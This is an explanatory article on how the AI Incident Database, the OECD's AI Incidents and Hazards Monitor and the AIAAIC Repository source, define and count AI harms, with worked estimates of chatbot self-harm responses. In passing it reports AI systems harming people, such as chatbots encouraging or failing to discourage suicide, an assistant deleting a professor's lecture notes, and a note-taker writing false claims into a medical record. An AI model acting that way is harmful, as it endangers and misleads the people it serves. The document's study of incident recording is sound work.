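# What public AI incident databases miss: news sourcing, coverage gaps and recorded trends

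## What are AI incident databases, and what are their counts used for?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in harm, or allegedly did. The events vary widely. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an AI note-taking tool that had reportedly written a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use into an Australian patient's medical record. It also listed a report that a Californian police officer had used a licence-plate camera system to track a woman he was seeing.

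Research and policy documents often refer to three collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AIAAIC Repository. All three depend mostly on what journalists, courts and regulators have already made public. People nevertheless cite the databases' totals as measures of how often AI goes wrong, so it matters what counts as an entry.

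### Where the three collections came from

The AIID is modeled on aviation's shared accident records. Its founder, McGregor (2026), dates the start of his work to late 2018 in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. AI systems were already causing harm by then, and he says companies were repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record. Aviation and nuclear power had such records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how American aviation uses them. Specialist teams investigate an accident at length and the National Transportation Safety Board publishes the results, so the whole industry can correct a fault that only one airline has experienced. Many people credit these shared databases with much of the improvement in commercial air safety over the decades.

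McGregor initially built his version with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, and the database opened to the public in November 2020. The Partnership wrote in its launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, that "avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation founded for the purpose, now runs the database. The database was intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who could change a design after reading about someone else's failure.

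The analogy holds only in part. Air accident investigators can examine the wreckage, whereas AI incidents are usually documented by news articles, which seldom explain what went wrong technically. Richards and her co-authors accept that the AIID falls short of its first purpose for this reason. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to collect official responses from the companies involved, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added in that period had one. McGregor had also expected corporations and governments to collect and share their own incident data in a federation that included the AIID, but he acknowledges that after eight years it has not formed in the way he hoped.

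*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers between May and July, from 1471 to 1618. By 21 September, the newest number was 1697. The spring total was slightly below the incident numbers then in use, so the AIID probably held a little under 1,700 incidents in September.

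The OECD, a policy institution, designed AIM mainly for policymakers rather than engineers, to help them learn which risks are real and which kinds of system cause them. The project entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, and an OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. When the OECD released the trial version, it said AIM was meant to supply real-time evidence for decisions about regulation and to inform a common framework under which countries could report incidents in compatible form.

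AIM is also many times larger than the AIID, largely because language models select its entries from a worldwide news feed, while the AIID depends on people to submit and edit each one. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in spring 2026. On 13 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page showed about 19,011 incidents and hazards combined. If the spring proportions still hold, more than a third of those entries are hazards, events in which no harm had yet happened. Quoting the total as a number of harms is therefore a mistake, regardless of how many cases AIM misses.

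The third collection, AIAAIC, is short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, it began that June as a private project to understand reputational risk and later became an open resource in the public interest. Its scope still partly reflects the original purpose. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites cases of demonstrable harm as well as cases in which a system's actual or perceived secrecy contributed to a backlash. A public dispute over an algorithm can therefore be included without proof of harm. The repository had more than 1,000 entries according to an undated beSpacific notice, *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, but that figure is probably well out of date.

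### Reports, incidents and hazards

In the AIID, a report is one article or document, and an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. Richards and her co-authors downloaded the database in March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. Some incidents had only one report, and one had 58. The distinction between reports and incidents matters when quoting a total, because a widely covered crash can add dozens of reports but only one incident.

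The definition of an incident is less settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the OECD was still calling "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024. McGregor's first definition covered situations in which AI systems caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. The AIID has since refined it, and the current wording includes alleged harm. The OECD's 2024 definitions use one term for harm that has happened and another for harm that might happen.

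| | AIID: incident | OECD: AI incident | OECD: AI hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the harm | It happened, nearly happened, or someone alleges it | It happened | It has not happened but plausibly could |
| Part played by AI | A system "is implicated" | The development, use or malfunction of a system led to the harm, directly or indirectly | The same three things could lead to it |
| What suffers | People, property or the environment | Health; critical infrastructure; human rights and legally protected rights; property, communities or the environment | The same list |

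A forecast shows the difference. On 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded a speech in which Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, warned that automation with AI might eliminate around 800,000 jobs in the country over the next 15 years. The entry's explanation, which a language model wrote, is that this is a hazard because the harm is potential. The entry counts towards AIM's 19,000. Under the AIID's definition the same news is not an incident, because nobody in the story had lost a job to AI or come close to it, and nobody alleged that they had.

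A case can also meet the AIID's definition of an incident but not AIM's. Two days later AIM added a story from South Korea in which a candidate had scored unusually high in the tax accountants' examination and others alleged that AI-enabled smart glasses were the reason. AIM's classifier labelled this a hazard because investigators had not yet confirmed anything. But the AIID's definition includes alleged harm, and under its guidance contributors need only give a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, so its editors could reasonably record the case as an incident.

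Neither definition is simply broader than the other. The AIID's requires less proof. The OECD's covers more possible future harm when hazards are included, and it explicitly lists violations of rights, which under the AIID's definition have to be inferred from harm to "people". A count of last year's AI incidents therefore has no fixed meaning unless the writer says which definition it uses.

### One source under several names

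Some well-known trackers reuse incidents from existing databases, so they are not additional evidence. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has its own website, charts and severity scores, but it takes its incidents from the AIID. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models process the AIID's reports and sort the incidents under five classification schemes, so that researchers can compare them in a standard form. The update also describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert human reviewers to test whether the models classify consistently enough for this purpose.

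MIT's classification is useful, but it cannot add cases that the AIID never received. MIT says on the tracker's page that reporting is voluntary and some sampling bias is inevitable, and that readers should treat the patterns as indicative and check them by other means. The chart in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* has the same limitation because it plots AIID figures, and Our World in Data warns that the real number is probably higher. If the AIID, the MIT tracker and Our World in Data all show a rise in some kind of incident, that counts as a single observation because all three use AIID data.

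AIM and the AIID collect their entries independently, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between the AIID and its own derivatives. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and an event that no newspaper covered will usually be missing from both. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from two separate surveys would be.

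### Who relies on the counts

The most widely read publication to use these counts is probably Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Its 2026 edition gives the AIID's count of 362 incidents for 2025 alongside the OECD's monthly counts, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That article also connects the growing record with the broader deployment of AI, an inference that requires more evidence than the counts alone.

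The OECD uses its own data more cautiously. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares grow, some shrink and some fluctuate. As its title indicates, the paper measures how media attention shifts between kinds of incident, which AIM can capture quite well. The OECD also calls AIM an automated "media discourse monitor" on its web page, a more modest description than most people who cite its totals would give.

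Academic researchers use the databases in several ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 incidents against the risks that US-listed companies disclose in their Securities and Exchange Commission filings, and looks for incidents whose type of risk the company had not mentioned. Because the study judges companies against the incident record, any bias in the record carries over into the result, and the paper acknowledges that the share of undisclosed incidents may differ for companies that get less press. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combines all three collections to study 1,331 incidents involving children, and warns in its limitations that its prevalence figures should not be read as global.

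Richards and her co-authors avoid the difficulty by studying how developers, victims and lawmakers behave after an incident becomes public. A collection of public incidents is the right material for that. The researchers still warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

The press also cites the counts. McGregor mentions that the *Guardian* relied on AIID analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". The database collects newspaper articles about fraud, and a newspaper then cites the collection as evidence of how much fraud there is. The conclusion may well be correct, but the later article is less independent of the earlier ones than it looks.

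### A sample of public events, not a census of harm

US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. AI developers had no such duty when the AI Incident Database (AIID) began, and the few duties legislators have introduced since are narrow. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says its contents represent "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, rather than everything people in the industry know has gone wrong. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also says the monitor's entries are probably only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards.

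A subset of harms can still be informative if chance alone decides which ones are recorded. If one harm in ten became an entry, regardless of type, multiplying the count by ten would give roughly the true total. But a fatal collision involving a driverless car is very likely to make the news, while a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes may never attract a journalist or a claimant with the money to sue (both examples come from Mengesha and colleagues). The reporting probability, the chance that a harm becomes an entry, is probably high for the collision and close to zero for the biased credit scoring, so no single multiplier can correct for both.

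Entries also differ in how much harm they cover. AIM has a single entry for a network that spread more than 3,000 deepfake videos about Canadian politics, with over 22 million views. It also has a single entry for an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later got back.

Mengesha and colleagues use the counts as a lower bound on harm, since the true harm of a given kind cannot be less than the harm already recorded, provided that the records are genuine and distinct. AIM in particular sometimes enters one event several times, but the researchers think underreporting is so widespread that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. These lower bounds cannot be used to rank harms by how common they are, however. If deepfake scams have more entries than biased credit decisions, the scams may be more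 common, or they may only be easier to write a story about.

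## How does a harm become a database entry?

A harm enters a database only if someone notices it and connects it with an AI system, someone writes about it publicly, and a contributor or a piece of software finds that account. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a funnel with six filters. Failing a single filter keeps a harm out, which is why a driverless car's fatal collision is much more likely to be reported than a biased credit score.

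### Six filters

A harm must pass through six stages to become a database entry. It must be noticeable (detection), and whoever notices it must recognise it as an AI failure rather than bad luck or a clerk's mistake (attribution). Somebody must then make a record, and the record must survive (recording). It must reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a regulator (disclosure). A contributor or a program must then pick up the report for the database (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

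An American chatbot's shocking answer has a high chance of reaching a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The answer shows that an AI system was involved, users' screenshots record it, and the company issues a public statement once the screenshots go viral. Harms have a moderate chance if people can detect and record them but attribution or disclosure is difficult. The researchers' examples are algorithmic bias cases that claimants take to court, incidents that surface in academic surveys but not in the media, and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security reasons. The biased credit-scoring model has a low chance, particularly in a country where English is not the main language. In the researchers' scenario, the lender eventually replaces the model and nobody ever names the pattern.

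The researchers say that the biases at each filter multiply, but they don't quantify them. The probabilities in the table below are all invented to illustrate how the biases multiply. Each is the chance that a harm passes a filter, given that it has passed the filters above it.

| Filter | What must happen | Conspicuous harm (invented) | Hidden harm (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 0.95 | 0.5 |
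| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Capture | A contributor or a program finds the report | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Scope | The report fits the definition | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| All six | The harm becomes an entry | about 0.59 | about 0.002 |

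The conspicuous harm becomes an entry about 59% of the time and the hidden one about 0.2% of the time, a difference of more than 300-fold, even though none of the hidden harm's individual chances is below one in ten. If 1,000 conspicuous harms and 100,000 hidden ones occurred in a year, the database would gain about 586 entries for the conspicuous kind and 180 for the hidden kind. A reader would conclude that the conspicuous harm was three times as common, when it was a hundred times rarer.

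Fixing one filter can still leave most harms out of the database. If a new law raised the hidden harm's chance of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.9, its overall chance of being recorded would rise ninefold, but only to 1.6%.

Real cases do not always pass the filters in this order. Incident 123 in the AIID involved a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in use than its developer had advertised. An individual patient could hardly have noticed this, but hospital-based researchers checked the algorithm's performance, so they both detected the harm and reported it. Such investigations can find harms that would otherwise go undetected, but they depend on somebody having the access and time to look.

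### From article to entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) used Google searches to build its first collection. According to its own account, two researchers, Yampolskiy and Olsson, assembled an initial set of links. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, then searched Google using keywords from these links and opened the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon added the relevant ones and other incidents found during the search, but left out results that were hypothetical or academic or that involved no real harm. An incident whose coverage appeared only on the fourth page would probably have been missed, however serious it was.

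Since then the database has relied on people who submit material through a public web form. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The named contributors averaged about 40 submissions each, but Richards and colleagues found in 2025 that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted only one. They also found that the most active submitters were current or former editors of the database.

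Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them, according to correspondence between the database and its contributors that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. The chance that an incident is recorded therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

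Who submits reports and what the news covers can affect which harms seem common. Richards and her co-authors counted seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one of them, a Black man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The researchers warn that the number of such police cases may partly reflect sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April, the editors attribute the many deepfake scams among their new entries to the prominence of such scams in reporting. The database publishes a leaderboard of top submitters and a chart of the outlets that supply its reports, so users can check part of its dependence on particular submitters and outlets.

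The number of reports attached to an incident was originally meant as a proxy for interest, but Richards and her co-authors decided against using it that way. A single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when further articles offered nothing new or interesting, or when they ran out of time. If one incident has twenty reports and another has two, the first may have had much more coverage, or its submitter may have searched for longer.

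After submission, an editor decides what the article is evidence of. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current procedure in a second version dated 1 October. The editor first files the article as a report, keeping its title, publication date and text. The editor then attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new one, usually with a neutral description of about 500 characters. Before creating an incident, the editor has to answer five questions:

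1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, Atherton and McGregor recommend a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. If a company's AI project exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in access control, the case fails, since no AI component caused the exposure. If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court decision and the lawyer files the document containing it, the case passes. If the lawyer catches the fake decision in a private draft, it is normally only a product error.

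Under the near-harm rule, an event can become an incident if something outside the system prevented the injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that was behaving dangerously. The event usually doesn't qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This rule is reasonable for a record of harm, but it leaves the database with few cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, so nobody can use it to work out how often safeguards succeed.

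The threshold for harm is fairly low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may qualify. An outage doesn't qualify, even if thousands of users report it, unless it had a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care. The editors do not investigate every claim. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are disputed, and may remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. An entry needs only one adequate source, and the editors prefer sources that are free to read.

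Material that fails the test may still show where AI could cause harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls such cases "issues" and reports that a backlog of them had built up in the review queue two years after the database's public launch. For example, a paper demonstrating a theoretical attack on a model is an issue until someone uses the attack against a real target. An issue is close to what the OECD calls a hazard, and the AIID's editors have said they intend to align the two terms.

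According to the AI Incident Database, its criteria are adaptive, and editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. This flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but it makes entry counts harder to compare across years, because a harm's chance of being judged in scope depends partly on when an editor read about it.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

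Even when the facts are clear, an editor may struggle to decide how many incidents to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes the kinds of case that regularly cause difficulty.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led to the government's resignation, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process. The harm also has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one entry for the whole scandal, Incident 101, although an editor could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident.

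Under the 2026 guide, editors date an ongoing episode by its first documented harm. If they cannot establish that date, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source. This order seems sensible, but it means that a chart of incidents by year shows a harm that lasted for many years as a single event in one year.

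Widely used systems raise a different problem, which Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity. A chatbot with millions of monthly users can mislead thousands of them in the same way even if it rarely makes mistakes. The database cannot have an entry for each case, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed recording "variants", which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors have not been able to treat repeated harms uniformly, because some sources give more detail than others. Several crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own entries, but Incident 711 covers an investigation that the US road safety regulator opened after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

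Disinformation campaigns are harder still, because they evolve for months and journalists often describe them only in general terms. The database has one entry for a Russian deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and another for the whole AI-assisted Russian effort to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and an event within it to have separate entries if each is useful on its own, and they ask editors to link the two. This helps people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the entries may count the same harm twice.

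Some harms appear only in the aggregate. Incident 348 is based on a finding that YouTube reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though one can argue that society was. Paeth and colleagues said in 2024 that the database deliberately indexed such cases. Atherton and McGregor's guide is narrower. It classifies a source that reports only an overall risor statistical disparity, without identifiable events, as an issue rather than an incident. A study that might have added to the incident count in 2024 might therefore not add to it now.

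Editors often lack facts that would settle a case. An outsider may not know which model a company used or how many people it affected. Sometimes nobody can find out, because the operator never kept adequate logs or someone destroyed them. It may also be impossible to know for certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory register would have missing information. They do not see this as a reason to give up, because aviation and cybersecurity have run useful reporting systems under similar uncertainty. They recommend recording the uncertainty openly. One classification scheme on the AIID's platform does this by marking each technical cause as known or potential.

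### From news feed to entry in the OECD's monitor

The process the OECD has used for AIM since November 2024 starts with Event Registry, a news platform that handles more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags it with concepts. AIM retrieves only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. If the articles describe people losing their benefits after "a computer error" and never mention AI, the event may not get such a tag, in which case AIM will not retrieve it.

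About 1,000 events a day reach the next step, where a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to an incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. This order reduces the larger model's workload, but the larger model never receives the discarded events, so an event can be lost if its summary omits the harm.

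The two models next classify the individual articles in each surviving event, this time using the articles' own text. The event takes whichever label is most common among its articles. In the OECD's example, the models first classify an event as an incident, but then label two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, the event is dropped. Checking the articles guards against a misleading summary. However, the mix of coverage can then decide whether AIM records a harm as having happened, because two articles about the dangers of a technology could outvote one that reports an actual injury.

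When the entry first appears, a third model, o3-mini, writes its title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. The model works from three articles from different outlets, which the system selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The OECD aims to balance popular outlets with fair geographical representation. AIID editors can correct a record if they later learn that, for example, the number of victims was wrong, but the OECD describes no equivalent step for AIM.

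Automatic labelling can make mistakes that a person would spot immediately. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Slovenian for "The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence"), looked up Slovenia in the 2024 version of AIM and found two entries. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and was apparently linked to Slovenia because an article mentioned that the company had used more electricity than the whole country. The OECD has since replaced that version, so the example is weak evidence of how often the present models make such mistakes. It is still a good reason to read an entry before relying on its country label.

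The last step is to check whether AIM already includes the event. The system converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then finds the ten existing entries with the closest embeddings, using cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. The o3-mini model judges whether any of the ten belongs with the new event. If none does, the system adds a new entry.

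This process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and the system keeps adding articles to an entry for four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage. It acknowledges that an article appearing later will probably be recorded as a separate event.

The OECD's methodology gives the yield from the 1,000 daily events as around 10 incidents or hazards. Elsewhere it gives AIM's average as 30 a day, without explaining the difference. AIM's totals fit the higher figure better. The monitor had 14,530 entries in spring 2026, and the OECD's front page showed about 17,991 around the end of September, or roughly 20 to 30 new entries a day. This rate is approximate because the OECD has also been reclassifying older entries, which may have changed the total.

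On either figure, the models reject at least 97% of the AI events they examine. Most of the rejected events are probably product launches, investments and other news that involves no harm. The number of genuine incidents among them is unknown because the methodology doesn't include an estimate.

### One harm, several entries

The funnel describes how harms go unrecorded, but databases also overcount. One harm can produce several entries, and articles that describe no particular harm can produce entries too.

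Duplicates arise mainly because news coverage of an incident often continues for more than four days. A death that a family blames on a chatbot may make the news when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's editors to attach the later articles to the original incident. In AIM, the article about the lawsuit becomes a new entry unless the similarity check catches it. Articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so the four-day window probably affects AIM's counts considerably.

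The other source of inflation is the composite narrative, an article about a pattern or a risk, such as a professional body's general warning about companion chatbots. These articles pass AIM's filters quite often. They have also entered the AIID, whose editors sometimes group closely related events in one entry when coverage treats them as a single story.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. In AIM they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose almost tenfold in a year, but the cleaned counts are too small to support any estimate of growth.

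The AIID had far fewer false matches, but two composite narratives distorted the result in another way. The researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composite narratives. Because a single entry can cover many victims, the researchers also had a language model estimate the number of harms each entry covered. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the composite narratives. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to promote suicide and other harms.

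Both sources have some value, and OpenAI's statement may well be better evidence of the problem's scale than any number of newspaper stories, because most such conversations never become public. But it is a mistake to add an estimate covering thousands of users to a list of individual deaths and then compare the total with one from a year when nobody had published an estimate.

Under the AIID's 2026 guide, general warnings and safety tests that harmed nobody would normally be classed as issues, not incidents, which should reduce the problem in new entries. But the guide applies by default only to new and actively revised incidents, and it leaves any broad clean-up of older ones to separate projects. Researchers who use earlier data still have to read the entries behind a count, even to treat it as a lower bound on individual cases, since the 77 entries in AIM contained only three such cases.

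Overcounting and undercounting are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different harms. Duplicates accumulate for harms that get heavy, prolonged press coverage, which were already the most likely to become entries. Suppose that, in the invented example above, each conspicuous harm that reaches the database produces three entries. A thousand conspicuous harms would then produce about 1,760 entries, while a thousand hidden ones would still produce about two, so the gap would grow from a little over 300-fold to almost 1,000-fold. Removing duplicates puts the total even further below the true number of harms, but it gives a less distorted picture of which harms are common.

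## Why are private and diffuse harms rarely recorded?

A harm can go unrecorded because nobody who knows about it will speak, or because there was no single event to report. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about self-harm and tells nobody has suffered a private harm. The conversation was a specific event, and the company may still have a copy, but no journalist will see it. If a generation of students came to reason less well because they relied on chatbots, that would be a diffuse harm. Even if everyone involved talked about it freely, a database editor would have no date, place or victim to enter.

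AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public", as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). This definition excludes private harms because they never become public, and diffuse harms because they are not sudden events.

The two causes need different remedies. A private harm can enter a database under its existing rules if a witness comes forward or a company publishes its own data. More witnesses would not help with a diffuse harm, because the editors would still have to decide what the incident was.

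### Harms that nobody reports

Even people who know what happened to them often don't report it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. The underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common, but there is little reason to expect deepfake victims to report more often. Most complaints never become news stories, so a news-based database could probably find an even smaller share of individual cases.

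Sometimes an incident goes unrecorded because the only person who knows about it has a reason to hide it. Li and colleagues note that students and employees who use generative AI against the rules may deliberately conceal it, so such incidents may be common but rarely appear in the databases. Of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied from the AIID and AIAAIC, 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating or organisations replacing human artists. Where the use was secret, somebody must have discovered it for it to be recorded.

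Underreporting can also distort the record of who is harmed. Li and colleagues found that most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves, such as the subject of a deepfake. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents. These victims have a clear grievance and someone else to blame. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot may not think of it as harm, or may be embarrassed to admit it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users, and that counting such harms might change the balance between users and bystanders. Their finding that generative AI mostly harms bystanders is therefore well supported for public incidents, but much less certain for harm in general.

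### Harms with no event to report

Li and colleagues say that harms which build up over time are unlikely to appear in the AIID or AIAAIC, because both define an incident as a single event. Their examples include the devaluation of human creativity and AI's contribution to global warming, which researchers can measure only over months or years. As a result, only three of their 499 incidents involved the resources needed to train and run generative AI, and they left environmental harms out of one chart because so few were recorded. These low counts are not evidence that data centres use little electricity.

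A diffuse harm may show up in a database as smaller incidents. When a developer trains an image generator on copyrighted art, an artist can sue, and the lawsuit can become an entry. The same practice might also make it harder for artists in general to earn a living over the next decade. Li and colleagues coded only the shorter-term harm because they did not want to speculate about a technology that changes so quickly. That rule is sensible, but it means even a careful analysis of the incidents leaves out the larger harm they may point to.

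Researchers in other fields have struggled with the same problem. Rob Nixon's 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* introduced the term "slow violence" for environmental damage that happens too gradually to look like violence. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights*, applies the term to AI. Most discussion of AI and human rights concerns particular rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression. Teo argues that AI can also gradually wear down the assumptions behind the human rights framework, including its view of the individual those rights protect. If people gradually stop expecting to be anonymous in public, for example, an editor has no dated event to record, as there would be if a government unlawfully scanned a crowd's faces (this example is not Teo's).

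The OECD's definition leaves more room for slow harms than AIAAIC's because it covers "an event, circumstance or series of events", and a circumstance need not be sudden. But AIM can record a lasting circumstance only when newspapers write about it, and it may add a new entry each time they return to it. The number of entries for a diffuse harm can therefore change with the amount of news coverage, even if the harm stays the same.

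Diffuse harms do sometimes become entries once an institution reacts to them. Li and colleagues describe magazines that received so many poor AI-generated submissions that editors closed their online submission portals. Each submission added to the editors' burden, but none would have been worth reporting on its own. Journalists could date and describe the closure of a portal. A lawsuit, a strike or an official inquiry can also give them a specific event to report, but many people who suffer a slow harm have no institution to take such a step on their behalf.

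Databases could widen their definitions to include such harms, but one entry about a general pattern can overwhelm a count of individual cases, as the composite narratives already in the databases show. An entry for "declining critical thinking" would have no clear start, no number of victims and no basis for comparison with the year before. For such harms, Mengesha and colleagues instead recommend prevalence surveys, which ask a sample of people about their experience, and data from the companies that run the systems. They recommend the same sources for harms that have become so common that a population survey would easily detect them, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent.

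### Chatbots and self-harm

Conversations about suicide and self-harm are one of the few areas where the databases can be compared with a company's own data. The AIM search by Mengesha and colleagues yielded only one individual American case for 2024 and three for 2025 after cleaning.

The individual cases mostly became public after a death or a lawsuit, but people talk to chatbots about their mental health far more often than such events occur. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In a spring 2025 survey, 12% of American teenagers used AI companions, chatbots designed to feel like a friend or partner, for emotional support. Such use creates many private occasions on which harm could occur, though it is not in itself a harm.

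The researchers therefore tried to estimate the number of harmful responses directly. They considered conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how many of these involved a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No public source gives the answer, so they combined several partial ones:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which numbered about 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the other months by assuming steady growth between known figures.
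2. They assumed that 18% of these users were American. They then scaled the number up to cover other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to a little over 60%.
3. They multiplied the result by 0.15%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that this share of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied it to all chatbots and to every month of both years.
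4. They multiplied again by the share of responses that were undesired. From OpenAI's published tests of successive models, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The table below works through a single week at three points. The July column uses the same assumption of steady growth.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | about 600 million | about 850 million |
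| American weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | about 165 million | 243 million |
| Conversations with signs of suicidal intent (0.15% of users) | about 51,000 | about 247,000 | about 365,000 |
| Assumed share with an undesired response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with an undesired response | about 31,000 | about 148,000 | about 29,000 |

For 2024, the method gives about 4 million relevant conversations, of which 2.4 million involved an undesired response. For 2025, it gives about 12 million conversations and 4 million undesired responses.

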